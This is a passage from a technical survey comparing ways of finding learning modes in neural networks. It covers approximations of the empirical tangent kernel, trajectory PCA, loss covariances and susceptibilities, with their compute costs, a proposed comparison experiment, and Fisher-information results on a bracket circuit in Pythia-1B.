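The trace kernel of Engel and colleagues adds up the separate kernels for each output, so opposite changes don't cancel. Before normalisation, its eigenvalues have the same sum as the full kernel's, but it drops every entry that links two different outputs. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland found that such entries are far from negligible in most practical networks. The trace kernel also takes much longer to compute, because it needs a gradient for every output. For a language model, Lin's reduction would help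 too, since 640 gradients of the rescaled hidden state give the same trace kernel as 262,144 gradients of word scores.

### Compressing the gradients

Random projection shortens each gradient to k random combinations of its entries and keeps dot products close to their original values. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, squared distances among N gradients can all stay within a fraction ε of their true values if k is more than 8 ln(N)/ε². Engel and colleagues used a k of 10,240 for 50,000 images, which gives an ε of about 0.09.

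| Network | Trace kernel | Projected trace kernel | Projected summed-logit kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Classifier with a backdoor | 50 hours | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |

Engel and colleagues measured these times on one GPU. Projection made the ResNet-18 calculation 347 times faster, but by their formulas the speed-up should be at most a factor of N/k, which is about 5. The dot products for the trace kernel take time N²OP, and projecting the gradients takes NOkP. Most of the speed-up probably came from the software, since they used an efficient program for projection and now consider suboptimal the method they used for the ordinary trace kernel in most of these experiments. With a probe set of 1,024 passages, projecting to 10,240 numbers would take more arithmetic than it saves, although it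 would still save memory.

Projection also distorts small eigenvalues more than large ones. Suppose 1,024 gradients have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, so every eigenvalue is 1. After each gradient is projected to 10,240 numbers, random-matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between about 0.47 and 1.73. An eigenvalue of 100 would stand out from this noise, but the order of the small ones would be meaningless. Projection is therefore better suited to finding a few strong modes than to studying the spectral tail, where Nikolaou and colleagues found that much of late training takes place.

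Using one layer at a time gives exact eigenvectors of that layer's kernel, but they may not be eigenvectors of the whole network's kernel.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, took three shortcuts to use a tangent kernel on Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They summed the logits, projected the gradients and used only LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights for fine-tuning. In Llama3-8B, the LoRA gradients have about 0.5 per cent as many entries as the full model's gradients. For each of four fields, such as medicine and law, they started with 1,000 examples and used the kernel to choose 9,000 similar ones from a general collection. Training on both sets raised Llama3-8B's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points for the 1,000 examples alone. The kernel is therefore useful at this size, but they used averages of its entries,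 not its eigenvectors.

Two of their checks would be too weak to support conclusions about eigenvectors. They report that gradients of different outputs have a similarity below 0.02, and conclude that the summed-logit kernel is close to the trace kernel. But with 100,000 outputs, each output has cross terms with 99,999 others. If those terms had the same sign and averaged just 0.001, their sum would be about 100 times the terms that the trace kernel keeps. The conclusion therefore also depends on how far the cross terms cancel.

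They also found that the kernel's cosine similarity with its starting value stayed above 0.99 during fine-tuning. If a kernel had two nonzero eigenvalues, 10 and 1, and training replaced the second eigenvector with an orthogonal one, the cosine similarity would still be 100/101, or about 0.990. A high value therefore shows that the strongest modes have stayed the same, but weaker ones may have changed.

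### Estimating the sum of the eigenvalues

When a summary of the eigenvalues is enough, Hutchinson's method can estimate their sum, called the trace. It averages ξ · Kξ over many random lists ξ of 1s and −1s. In the two-weight network, ξ · Kξ is 4 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1). The average is 2.5, the sum of the eigenvalues 2 and 0.5.

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) describes how to use the same products to estimate an effective rank, which is the squared trace of K divided by the trace of K². The squared length of Kξ averages to the trace of K², so the same product can be used to estimate both traces. The two-weight network has an effective rank of 6.25/4.25, or about 1.5, because one of its two modes is much stronger than the other.

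*Hutch++* (2020) needs fewer random lists when a few eigenvalues make up most of the total. It first finds the leading directions and computes their share exactly, then estimates the rest. Its accuracy falls when the eigenvalues are spread more evenly. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) includes Hutch++ in a software package that also finds leading modes, both without storing the kernel.

A matrix's trace contains no information about its eigenvectors, and some methods of estimating the trace can't be extended to find them. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (Hirsch and Pichi, 2025) makes this point about an alternative estimator that doesn't allow multiplying the matrix by arbitrary vectors.

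Nikolaou and colleagues' spectral position also avoids eigenvectors. It equals

‖gradient with respect to weights‖² / (trace × ‖gradient with respect to outputs‖²)

where both gradients are of the loss. For the two-weight network at the start of training, this is 2.5/(2.5 × 2) = 0.5, the same value as the full calculation gives. Measuring it throughout training less than doubled the total compute and memory.

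### The distilled kernel

In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) use a three-stage method that reduces the number of inputs as well as the size of the gradients. They estimate that a plain calculation for ResNet-50 on all 1.3 million ImageNet images would take at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

1. Create a small set of synthetic images whose internal activations resemble those of the real data. This reduces the number of gradients by a factor of 20 to 100.
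2. Shorten each gradient by random projection.
3. Divide the images into clusters and use eigenvectors to combine the gradients into a few synthetic ones. Some represent the main directions within a cluster, and others represent directions that no cluster covers well.

In their main experiment, on ResNet-18 and a ten-class image dataset, Mahowald and colleagues report cutting time and storage by up to five orders of magnitude. They reduced 500 gradients to 5, and kernel regression still matched the network's prediction on 78 per cent of test images.

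The synthetic images determine which modes the method can find, just as a probe set does. If we keep only input A in the two-weight network and reconstruct the rest of the kernel from it, B's entry with itself is 0.75²/1.25 = 0.45 instead of 1.25, and only one mode is left. Mahowald and colleagues' theory describes how much a good choice of inputs reduces this loss.

Besides predictions, the paper measured how much of the variance in the kernel's leading subspace the synthetic gradients covered. They covered more than gradients chosen by simpler methods, especially when very few were kept. This is relevant to modes, but it compares ways of compressing the gradients and doesn't establish that each eigenvector is preserved through all three stages. In each class, 31 to 41 eigenvectors contained 95 per cent of the variance, but the other 5 per cent could still matter for patterns that a network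 learns late. The eigenvectors assign values to synthetic images, so a researcher would have to extend them to real images before interpreting them.

### Which approximations have passed a test on eigenvectors?

| Kernel or estimate | What it preserves | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Summed logits | Predictions in trained networks, but not kernel entries | Entries, largest and smallest eigenvalues, predictions |
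| Trace | Sum of the eigenvalues, before normalisation | Predictions |
| Random projection | Kernel entries approximately, and large eigenvalues better than small ones | Entries and predictions |
| One layer | Exact eigenvectors of that layer's kernel | Known algorithms and grammar labels |
| Trace estimate | Sum of the eigenvalues | Not applicable to eigenvectors |
| Distilled | Predictions and much of the leading subspace | Predictions and share of variance covered |

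Apparently nobody has compared the leading eigenvectors of the summed-logit, trace or projected kernels with those of the full kernel in a trained network. The comparison would need few computing resources on a small network. Lin's modular addition network has 841 inputs and 29 outputs, so its full kernel has 24,389 rows and takes about 2.4 GB. Researchers could map the eigenvectors of each approximate kernel to directions in weight space and measure their subspace overlap with those of the full kernel. They could then apply the best approximation to larger models.

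### Methods that compare checkpoints

Trajectory PCA and per-example loss curves require only forward passes, but at many checkpoints. Nikolaou and colleagues use a common estimate that training takes six operations per weight per token. A forward pass accounts for about a third of this. Running 100 checkpoints on Lin's 65,536 tokens would take about as much compute as training the model on 2.2 million tokens, which is a tiny fraction of the total for a model trained on billions.

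Storage is a larger expense. A checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so 100 of them take 1.6 TB. Neither method is possible when a developer releases only the final weights, as many do. Outside researchers therefore mostly have to use model families such as Pythia, whose checkpoints are public.

The two methods' records also differ in size. The table of losses for this example takes 26 MB, while with a vocabulary as large as Gemma's, all the word scores would take 69 GB per checkpoint. Trajectory PCA can avoid storing the word scores because it needs only the dot products between checkpoints to find their PCA scores. Researchers could process a few passages at a time and add up the dot products in a 100-by-100 table.

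POLCA takes more compute because it also needs directions in weight space and the slope of every token's loss along each one. Kangaslahti and colleagues used 30 directions and 70 intervals between checkpoints. Forward differentiation can compute every token's slope along one direction in a single pass, so the slopes take about 2,100 passes over the probe set. Finding the directions takes further passes to multiply vectors by the Hessian, which is too large to store.

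Memory use also grows in proportion to the number of weights. Storing 30 directions takes 4.8 GB for a model with 40 million weights and would take 960 GB for one with 8 billion. The lists in Lanczos iteration are much smaller because they have one entry per output rather than one per weight. Developers also rarely save checkpoints as often as POLCA's Taylor approximation requires.

### Methods that sample weights

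The main computation for susceptibilities and the loss kernel is running the whole probe set on every sampled set of weights. *The Loss Kernel* uses 7,500 draws and 10,000 images, which requires 75 million forward passes. SGLD also has to compute a gradient on a batch of training data at every step. Memory isn't a problem, since the losses from all the draws take only 300 MB. Separate runs can use separate machines.

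The number of draws limits the kernel's rank and accuracy. With S draws, the covariance matrix has at most S − 1 eigenvalues above zero, however many examples it covers. The estimated correlation between two unrelated losses differs from zero by about 1/√S, which is 0.05 for 400 draws and 0.012 for 7,500. Successive SGLD draws resemble one another, so the real errors are larger.

The computation needed for susceptibilities grows in proportion to the number of components, because each component needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues used 400 draws for each of 16 attention heads. At the same rate, the 410 components that Gordon and colleagues measured in a model with 1.4 billion weights would need 164,000 draws, each requiring a pass over the probe set. Measuring fewer components would reduce this number, but the modes would miss any pattern that only the unmeasured components distinguish.

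Loss correlations don't have this extra factor, which may be why researchers have used them on larger models, including Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. More compute reduces the sampling error, but it can't correct for sampled weights that are too far from the original model.

### Costs compared

The cost column below shows how many tokens the same model could train on with the compute each method uses. The estimates use published settings and one probe set of 65,536 tokens, with 100 checkpoints for trajectory PCA and loss curves. Each Lanczos product counts as two training passes. The figures are rough, but they differ by enough to show which methods need a lot of compute.

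By this estimate, finding 25 eigenvectors for one matrix in an 8-billion-weight model would take far less compute than even a short training run. Compute therefore doesn't explain why the largest model in the first row has only 270 million weights.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Equivalent training tokens | Largest model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNTK eigenvectors | One checkpoint | Backward and forward differentiation for each product | 6.6 million for 25 eigenvectors of one matrix | 270 million weights (Gemma-3-270M) |
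| Approximate eNTK without eigenvectors | One checkpoint | One or more gradients per input | 65,536 with summed logits, plus projection | 8 billion (Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B) |
| Trajectory PCA | Many checkpoints | Saving checkpoints and outputs | 2.2 million | 44 million (image classifiers) |
| Per-example loss curves | Many checkpoints | Saving checkpoints | 2.2 million | 1.5 billion (language model) |
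| POLCA | Closely spaced checkpoints and training data | Hessian eigenvectors and slopes along each direction | 140 million, plus the eigenvectors | 40 million (language model) |
| Susceptibilities | One checkpoint and training data | Separate samples for each component | 8.7 million per component, plus sampling | 1.4 billion (Pythia) |
| Loss kernel and loss correlations | One checkpoint and training data | Thousands of passes over the probe set | 160 million, plus sampling | 8 billion (Llama 3.1 8B) |

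## Do the methods find the same modes?

Different methods can return different modes from the same network even when all of them work perfectly, so we need to know how much disagreement to expect before interpreting it. We can calculate the expected disagreement for a network whose outputs are linear in its weights.

### What trajectory PCA does to kernel eigenvectors

Let ψᵢ be the kernel's eigenvectors, each of length 1, and let aᵢ = ψᵢ · y be the amount of ψᵢ in the target y. If the kernel is constant and the outputs start at zero, the outputs at time t are

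f(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ (1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)) ψᵢ

Each eigenvector contributes its share of the target times a learning curve that rises from 0 to 1. PCA finds patterns whose scores are uncorrelated across checkpoints. But the learning curves all rise, so any two of them are positively correlated for any choice of checkpoints. So if the target uses two or more eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, PCA has to mix them, and none of them can be a principal component of a single run.

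The next table shows the size of this effect in the two-input network. It gives the amounts of the shared mode (eigenvalue 2) and the difference mode (eigenvalue 0.5) in the target and in the first principal component, PC1.

| Checkpoints | Target (shared, difference) | PC1 (shared, difference) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 0.80, 0.60 | 96% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 1 | 0.06, 1.00 | Over 99.9% |
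| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 0.37, 0.93 | 98% |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 100% |

In the first row, one component explains nearly all the variance but isn't close to either eigenvector. With later checkpoints, PC1 is almost entirely the kernel's weaker mode, because the network has already learned the stronger one. The last row shows the earlier case, where PCA misses a mode that the target doesn't use.

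Using many runs changes the result. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* derives the PCA matrix for linear models that start from many different random weights. Apart from a correction for the average, the matrix is a sum of two parts. One part comes from the target and mixes the eigenvectors, as in a single run. The other comes from the random starting points and has exactly the kernel's eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues are proportional to

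[1 − (1 − αλᵢ)^(2T)] / (2 − αλᵢ)

where α is the step size and T is the number of steps, with a checkpoint at every step. With α = 0.1, the ratio between the eigenvalues of our two modes is 3.4 when T is 2, close to the kernel's own ratio of 4. When T is 100, it is only 1.08. After long training, the starting points contribute almost equally to every mode, so this part no longer shows which modes the kernel ranks highest.

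The paper illustrates the split with 50 training examples and starting weights that vary little compared with the true weights. The target accounts for the largest PCA eigenvalues, and the random starts account for the small ones. In such a case, the components researchers usually plot, those with the largest eigenvalues, are the ones that mix kernel eigenvectors.

Noise from small training batches would bring PCA's modes closer to the kernel's. In the paper's model, the noise adds a term that has the same eigenvectors as the kernel. Its eigenvalues are proportional to λᵢ/(2 − αλᵢ), so they stay in the same order as the kernel's. This term grows as training continues. But the noise has a constant size in the model, and in a network that fits its training data exactly, it shrinks as the errors do.

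These results hold for any model with a fixed kernel, and some evidence suggests they are relevant to deep networks. On CIFAR-10, the paper compares the training paths of deep networks with those of linear models, using the variant of PCA for probability distributions. Axes computed from the linear models alone preserved the distances between the deep networks fairly well, though not as well as axes computed with the deep networks included. Mao and colleagues also trained networks from widely scattered starting predictions. The predictions were still scattered after 0.5 per cent of training, but a few dimensions were enough to describe the complete paths. We would expect this if the target determined the leading components.

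### What the localized posterior does to them

We can compare the localized posterior with the kernel under four assumptions: the outputs are linear in the weights near the checkpoint, the loss is half the squared error, the probe set is the training set, and the checkpoint minimises the loss. The localized posterior is then a normal distribution.

1. Let β be the inverse temperature, which multiplies the total loss, and let γ set the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. The covariance matrix of the weights is (βJᵀJ + γI)⁻¹. JᵀJ is the curvature of the total loss, so the weights vary least where the loss curves most.
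2. A weight change δ alters the outputs by Jδ, so the covariance matrix of the outputs is C = J(βJᵀJ + γI)⁻¹Jᵀ.
3. C has the same eigenvectors as the kernel K = JJᵀ, but each eigenvalue λ becomes λ/(βλ + γ).
4. If rᵢ is the error on input i at the checkpoint, the covariance of the losses on inputs i and j is

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = rᵢrⱼCᵢⱼ + ½Cᵢⱼ²

The term rᵢrⱼCᵢⱼ is the product of the two loss gradients, weighted by the inverse curvature.

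Step 3 can almost erase the kernel's ranking. The table uses β = 1, and its last column gives the correlation between the losses on A and B when the network has fitted both exactly.

| γ | Eigenvalue of shared mode | Eigenvalue of difference mode | Ratio | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 3.94 | 0.35 |

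With a weak pull towards the checkpoint, the two modes have nearly equal eigenvalues, and a little sampling error could mix them. C is nearly proportional to K when the pull is strong, meaning that γ is large compared with βλ, so the γ required depends on the curvature. This may partly explain why the neighbours of an image in *The Loss Kernel* depended on γ, although that network had a different loss and its outputs weren't linear in its weights.

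Lin makes a similar point about influence functions, concluding that they aren't directly related to the leading eNTK eigenvectors because their inverse Hessian suppresses the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive. In the linear case above, C keeps the eigenvectors and mainly changes their order. Comparing the 25 leading modes from each method could then fail to match them even if the full sets were identical.

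Two papers on Bayesian models describe the same relationship. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that the usual normal approximation linearizes the network around a minimum of the loss, while the original tangent kernel linearizes it around the initial weights. Computing the eNTK at the trained checkpoint removes this difference. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) shows that for a model linear in its weights, the covariance of the outputs equals the tangent kernel before the model is fitted to any data, but not afterwards. In our formula, this is the case β = 0, where C = K/γ.

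Iba reaches a related result for ordinary statistical models with a weak prior, where γ hardly matters. If the model is correct and there are plenty of data, the covariance matrix of the losses should, in theory, have one eigenvalue near 1 for each parameter and the rest near 0. When Iba fitted a two-parameter distribution to the estimated lifespans of 59 women from ancient Egypt, two eigenvalues were large and the other 57 were negligible. When a cubic curve was fitted to 30 points with the noise level given, four eigenvalues were nonzero, one for each coefficient. The number of large eigenvalues therefore reflects how many parameters the data determine, and we can't use it to identify which patterns a small weight change alters most.

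### Squared errors create extra modes

When a network fits every example exactly, the errors rᵢ are zero and only the term ½Cᵢⱼ² remains. Squaring each entry of a matrix usually changes its eigenvectors and can increase the number of modes.

The third input from earlier, C, shows this. Its kernel entries with A, B and itself are all 1. The network has two weights, so its outputs on the three inputs can change in only two independent ways, and the kernel's eigenvalues are 3, 0.5 and 0. Squaring every kernel entry, as a strong pull towards the checkpoint would do up to scale, changes the eigenvalues to 3.08, 1.00 and 0.04. The third mode, whose eigenvalue is no longer zero, contrasts C with A and B. It comes from the products of the two output modes, and no small weight change can change the outputs in this pattern.

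Loss curves have the same complication. With η = 1, the losses on A and B during training are

¼[exp(−4t) ± 2exp(−2.5t) + exp(−t)]

with a plus sign for A and a minus sign for B. The network has two modes, but each loss curve contains three rates of decay. In general, m modes with different eigenvalues can produce up to m(m + 1)/2 rates. Counting the distinct shapes among loss curves would therefore not tell us how many modes a network has.

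We can also write susceptibilities in terms of the kernel. Suppose the network fits every example exactly, and we sample only the weights of one component. Let C_c be the output covariance matrix from step 2, computed from that component's weights alone. The susceptibility of the component to example i is then

χᵢ = −½ [average of C_c(i, j)² over j − average of C_c(i, j)² over all pairs]

An example has a negative susceptibility for a component if its links through that component, both to itself and to other examples, are stronger than average. For the weight w₁, the layerwise kernel has entries 9/8 for A with itself, 3/8 for A with B, and 1/8 for B with itself. The average squared entry is 0.70 for A and 0.08 for B, so A's susceptibility is negative and B's is positive, as we found earlier.

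The formula averages over j, so it discards information about which examples are linked. Two groups of examples could depend on separate patterns in the same component and still have the same susceptibility. Other components might distinguish the groups, but they are not guaranteed to. So even in this ideal case, susceptibilities and kernel eigenvectors need not give the same modes.

### When agreement proves little

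Some agreement between methods follows from algebra. *SliceFine* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning small parts of pretrained networks, reports that PCA and the tangent kernel agree across layers. But it compares PCA on a layer's activations with the matrix of dot products between the same activations, and these have the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to scale, for any centred table of numbers. The overlapping curves confirm that the software works, not that two methods found the same structure. Comparing activation PCA with Lin's kernel for the final matrix of a transformer wouldn't be an independent test either, because the two have a similar overlap.

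Training can also build the network's outputs into the kernel. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) analyses a two-layer linear network with one output, trained from small weights. Once the first layer's weight matrix is close to rank one, the outputs on the training set are cv, where c is a number and v is a list with one value per input, and the kernel is

K = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ

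where X holds the inputs as columns. The second term has the same pattern as the outputs. If the inputs are at right angles to one another and have equal length, XᵀX is a multiple of the identity matrix and the kernel's leading eigenvector is exactly v. Outputs that grow along v would also give PC1 = v. The two methods would agree perfectly, but both would only be describing the network's current answers.

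If a network's kernel changes during training, neither perfect agreement between the methods nor the mixing in our first table is guaranteed. Instead of a constant kernel, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) assumes only that the relative influence of one example on others, such as its ranking, stays fairly stable during training. This can be enough to predict which examples will help one another, but the eigenvectors may still change, because a small change in the kernel can rotate two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close.

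### Three kinds of agreement

No published study appears to compute modes with methods from two of the four families on the same network and probe set, then report how much the modes overlap. The closest comparisons measure different things.

| Agreement in | Question | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Do the results change at the same training step? | Unrelated skills can develop together |
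| Subspace | Do the modes span the same patterns over the probe set? | The task or architecture may fix the patterns |
| Grouping | Do the same examples end up together? | The examples may share something obvious, such as the same token |

The clearest claim about timing comes from Xu, who applied three spectral analyses to the same training runs. The analyses used the weight updates in a sliding window, PCA on the total movement from the initial weights, and the singular values of individual attention matrices. In all three, the leading directions separated while the network was memorising, became more distinct when it grokked, and then stabilised.

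All three analyses start from the weights, although Xu calls them independent. The movement away from the initial weights is the sum of the updates, so an unusually large set of updates would affect analyses of both. Matching timing also doesn't show that the directions match. In Xu's runs, the two largest singular values of the attention matrices were nearly equal just before grokking. Singular directions are unstable when their singular values are that close, so two analyses could detect the same event and return different directions.

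Other evidence about timing involves at most one of the four families at a time. Carroll and colleagues used trajectory PCA and the local learning coefficient on the same transformers, but the coefficient gives one number per checkpoint rather than a mode. In Wang and colleagues' language model, susceptibilities agree with the coefficient, but this comparison has the same limitation.

**Subspace.** Chiefa and colleagues come closest to testing whether the methods find the same subspace. They computed the kernel's eigenvectors throughout training and plotted them alongside the network's output at the same steps. They also found that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues were orthogonal to the directions that don't affect any of the measured quantities, so the leading modes lay where the data could constrain them. But when they calculated overlaps, they compared the eigenvectors only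 with the known answer, which is a single function, and not with principal components of the network's path. A single function can lie in the span of several eigenvectors even if PCA would divide that span differently.

An overlap should also be compared with the value expected for random directions. In the first row of our table, the squared inner product of PC1 with the leading eigenvector of the two-input network is 0.64, but a random direction in the plane would average 0.5. If we compare both components with both eigenvectors, the overlap is 2 out of 2, as it would be for any two pairs of perpendicular directions in the plane.

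In Kangaslahti and colleagues' addition transformer, plain loss curves and POLCA's projected curves group the digits differently. Both methods belong to the same family, but POLCA is designed to separate skills that plain curves mix, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either result is wrong.

A control experiment by Gordon and colleagues partly compares the localized posterior with a tangent kernel. When they removed the preference for low loss, which in our derivation turns C into K/γ, they found fewer clusters, and some distinctions between tokens disappeared. If the derivation applies, weighting by inverse curvature changes which examples belong together. But the derivation applies only if the noise is small enough for the outputs to change linearly. Also, susceptibilities depend on averages of squared kernel entries, not on the kernel's eigenvectors.

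In Kreer and colleagues' retraining test on images, loss covariances did about as well as the gradient-based method EK-FAC. This doesn't show that their leading modes match, because two sets of scores can have similar accuracy and still make different errors.

### An experiment that would settle it

The one-layer transformer that Lin trained on addition modulo 29 is a good test network. It has four attention heads, a 64-dimensional internal state and 256 MLP neurons. There are only 841 possible inputs, so the probe set can include all of them. The waves the network uses depend on the random seed, which provides a useful control.

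1. Train 20 networks from different seeds and save the outputs at many checkpoints. Each checkpoint gives 841 × 29 = 24,389 scores. Subtract each input's average score.
2. Compute the leading modes of the final eNTK and of the training path. Choose the number of modes, k, in advance, using separate networks.
3. Sample the localized posterior and record the outputs as well as the losses. The output covariances can be compared directly with the eNTK, which shows the effect of the curvature. Comparing output covariances with loss covariances then shows the effect of the errors and of squaring.
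4. To include loss curves, convert each output mode into a loss mode by multiplying the output changes by the derivatives of the loss. Each mode then has 841 values, one per input.
5. Measure the subspace overlap for every pair of methods in each network, and report the average with a 95 per cent confidence interval across the 20 networks. If the overlaps had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would extend about 0.23 either side of the average.
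6. Cluster the inputs with each method's modes and compare the groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

Random subspaces would be too easy a control, because five random directions among 24,389 overlap another five by only about 0.001. A harder control is to compare the trained network's path with the kernel of its untrained version. Another is to compare one network's path with the final kernel of a second network that uses different waves. If the overlap between the two networks is as high as the overlap within one, the agreement comes from the task and architecture. Researchers should also remove the pattern of the network's final outputs from both sets of modes and measure the overlap again, because training can build that pattern into the kernel.

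Researchers could use the final kernel and the targets to predict the whole training path, run PCA on the prediction, and compare it with PCA on the real path. The derivations suggest that this would be more informative than asking whether principal components equal eigenvectors. Researchers could do the same for the localized posterior by calculating C from K, β and γ. A close match would mean that the methods detect the same structure and combine it differently. A poor match could mean that the kernel changed too much during training or, for the posterior, that the sampled weights moved too far for a linear approximation. The formulas above assume squared error, so researchers would need to train the network with that loss or replace JᵀJ with the curvature of the loss it uses.

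It would also help to report how much of the target the leading eigenvectors contain. *Learnable Spectral Activations* (2026) defines this share for the top m eigenvectors as

E(m) = Σᵢ aᵢ² / ‖y‖²

where the sum runs from 1 to m. If E(m) is small, we should expect trajectory PCA to miss many of the kernel's leading modes. The paper first subtracts the target's average over the inputs, which can change the answer. In the two-input network with target (√2, 0), E(1) is 0.5 without this step and 0 with it, because the shared mode has the same value on both inputs.

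The computation should be feasible. Computing the loss kernel of Inception-v1 for 10,000 ImageNet images took three hours on four A100 GPUs, and this transformer is much smaller. If the methods agree here, researchers could repeat the comparison on a small Pythia model, using two seeds as the control between networks.

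## Do the modes match what interventions show?

Even if the methods agree on a mode, the network may not use it. Lin's best eigenvector for nouns almost perfectly separates passages that continue with a noun from other passages, but it could be tracking something that often comes with nouns, such as a preceding "the". A network can also contain information that has no effect on its output. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) could read the nesting depth of brackets from an early layer of the language model Pythia-1B before any training, with an R² of 0.864, even though an untrained model doesn't use nesting depth to predict brackets.

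Matching modes with labels is therefore correlational evidence. A causal test would remove or amplify a mode and check a prediction about which outputs change. Suppose the two-weight network has learned to output √2 on A and 0 on B. If we remove the component of its weights along the difference mode, both outputs become 0.71.

In a linear network, this result follows from algebra. In any other network, the same algebra predicts the effect of very small weight changes, so researchers would learn nothing new about the mode by confirming that prediction. A useful test needs a prediction that could fail. For example, researchers could move Gemma's weights along the noun eigenvector until the model's predictions change noticeably, then check on new text whether its predictions of nouns change much more than its predictions of verbs. They would also need to try random directions, scaled to change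 the outputs by the same total amount, because leading eigenvectors change outputs more than random directions of the same length do.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues used interventions to test the geometry of the loss, on which susceptibilities depend. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets of four types and scored its predictions wherever the next token was a closing bracket. The correct closing bracket matches the most recent one still open. The model's top prediction was right at 59.5 per cent of these positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also valid. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

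Switching off each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) and combining the results with other standard tests gave a circuit of 26 components. These encode each bracket, track the open ones, look up the type needed, convert it to a closing bracket and shape the final prediction.

Another intervention supports this account. When Ji and colleagues removed the directions that store the open brackets from the outputs of the components that write them, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

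### Fisher information and the number of constrained directions

To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues moved one component's weights by a small amount u, in units of the typical weight in each matrix. They then computed K(u), the average KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. For small changes,

K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where F is the component's Fisher information matrix. If the weights move randomly, with standard deviation r, the average divergence is ½r² times the trace of F.

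The Fisher matrix equals JᵀΣJ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits and Σ weights each change in the logits by its effect on the probabilities. Without Σ, it would be JᵀJ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the eNTK. The Fisher trace for one component is therefore the sum of the eigenvalues of that component's eNTK after reweighting by Σ.

When the loss is quadratic, the sampling estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) is

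q = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of F, τ sets the preference for low loss, and r sets how far the pull towards the checkpoint lets the weights spread. When τr² is small, q is proportional to the Fisher trace. When τr² is large, every direction with an eigenvalue well above 1/(τr²) adds about ½, so q counts the constrained directions.

For the two-weight network, we can use JᵀJ in place of F. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so q is 0.99 when τr² is 100. Tripling both outputs multiplies the trace by nine but raises q only to 1.00. The trace measures how strongly the weights affect the outputs, while the count measures how many independent ways they affect them. In Pythia-1B, the eigenvalues have no clear gap, so the count depends on the chosen τr².

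### Which measures follow a component's causal effect?

Ji and colleagues measured every component at all 154 public checkpoints. They defined a component's causal effect as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. They then computed rank correlations between changes in each geometric measure and changes in causal effect from one checkpoint to the next, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

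The table also includes the gain Fisher, the Fisher information for a single number that scales the component's whole output. The count uses a τr² of one million. All values are medians.

| Correlation of changes with | Fisher trace | Gain Fisher | Count of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own effect | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| The median effect of all components | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
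| A random other component's effect | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Own effect, 26 circuit components only | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Own effect, 118 other components only | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

A component's Fisher trace follows that component's own effect barely better than it follows the median effect of all components. It can therefore indicate when components in general became more important, but is much less informative about which ones did. Part of the association is still specific to individual components, because 82 per cent of the traces matched their own component's effect better than they typically matched other components' effects.

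The gain Fisher is specific to each component, but it's almost an intervention itself. Switching off a component scales its output to zero, and the gain Fisher measures the effect of scaling the output slightly. So the correlation of 0.97 mainly shows that small and large versions of the same intervention agree.

The count of directions is also specific to a component, but it barely tracks the causal effects of circuit components. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions that are already constrained. This growth increases the trace without changing the count.

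At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a circuit and had only 177 positions to score. When they gave every weight the same absolute spread instead of one relative to its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56, so the agreement depends partly on this choice of scale.

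Redundant components complicate the comparison further. Switching off all eight attention heads in the first layer together does far more damage than the sum of the effects of switching off each one separately. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71), but not with changes in the joint effect (0.03). A measure of how two components interact beyond what the Fisher matrix captures correlated only weakly with the effects of removing pairs. On three new sets of strings, the correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 for circuit pairs and about 0.05 for control pairs.

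This study doesn't test susceptibilities or kernel eigenvectors directly. Its measures give one number per component rather than a pattern over inputs. It also covers only one model and one synthetic task.

### How far do the sampled weights move?

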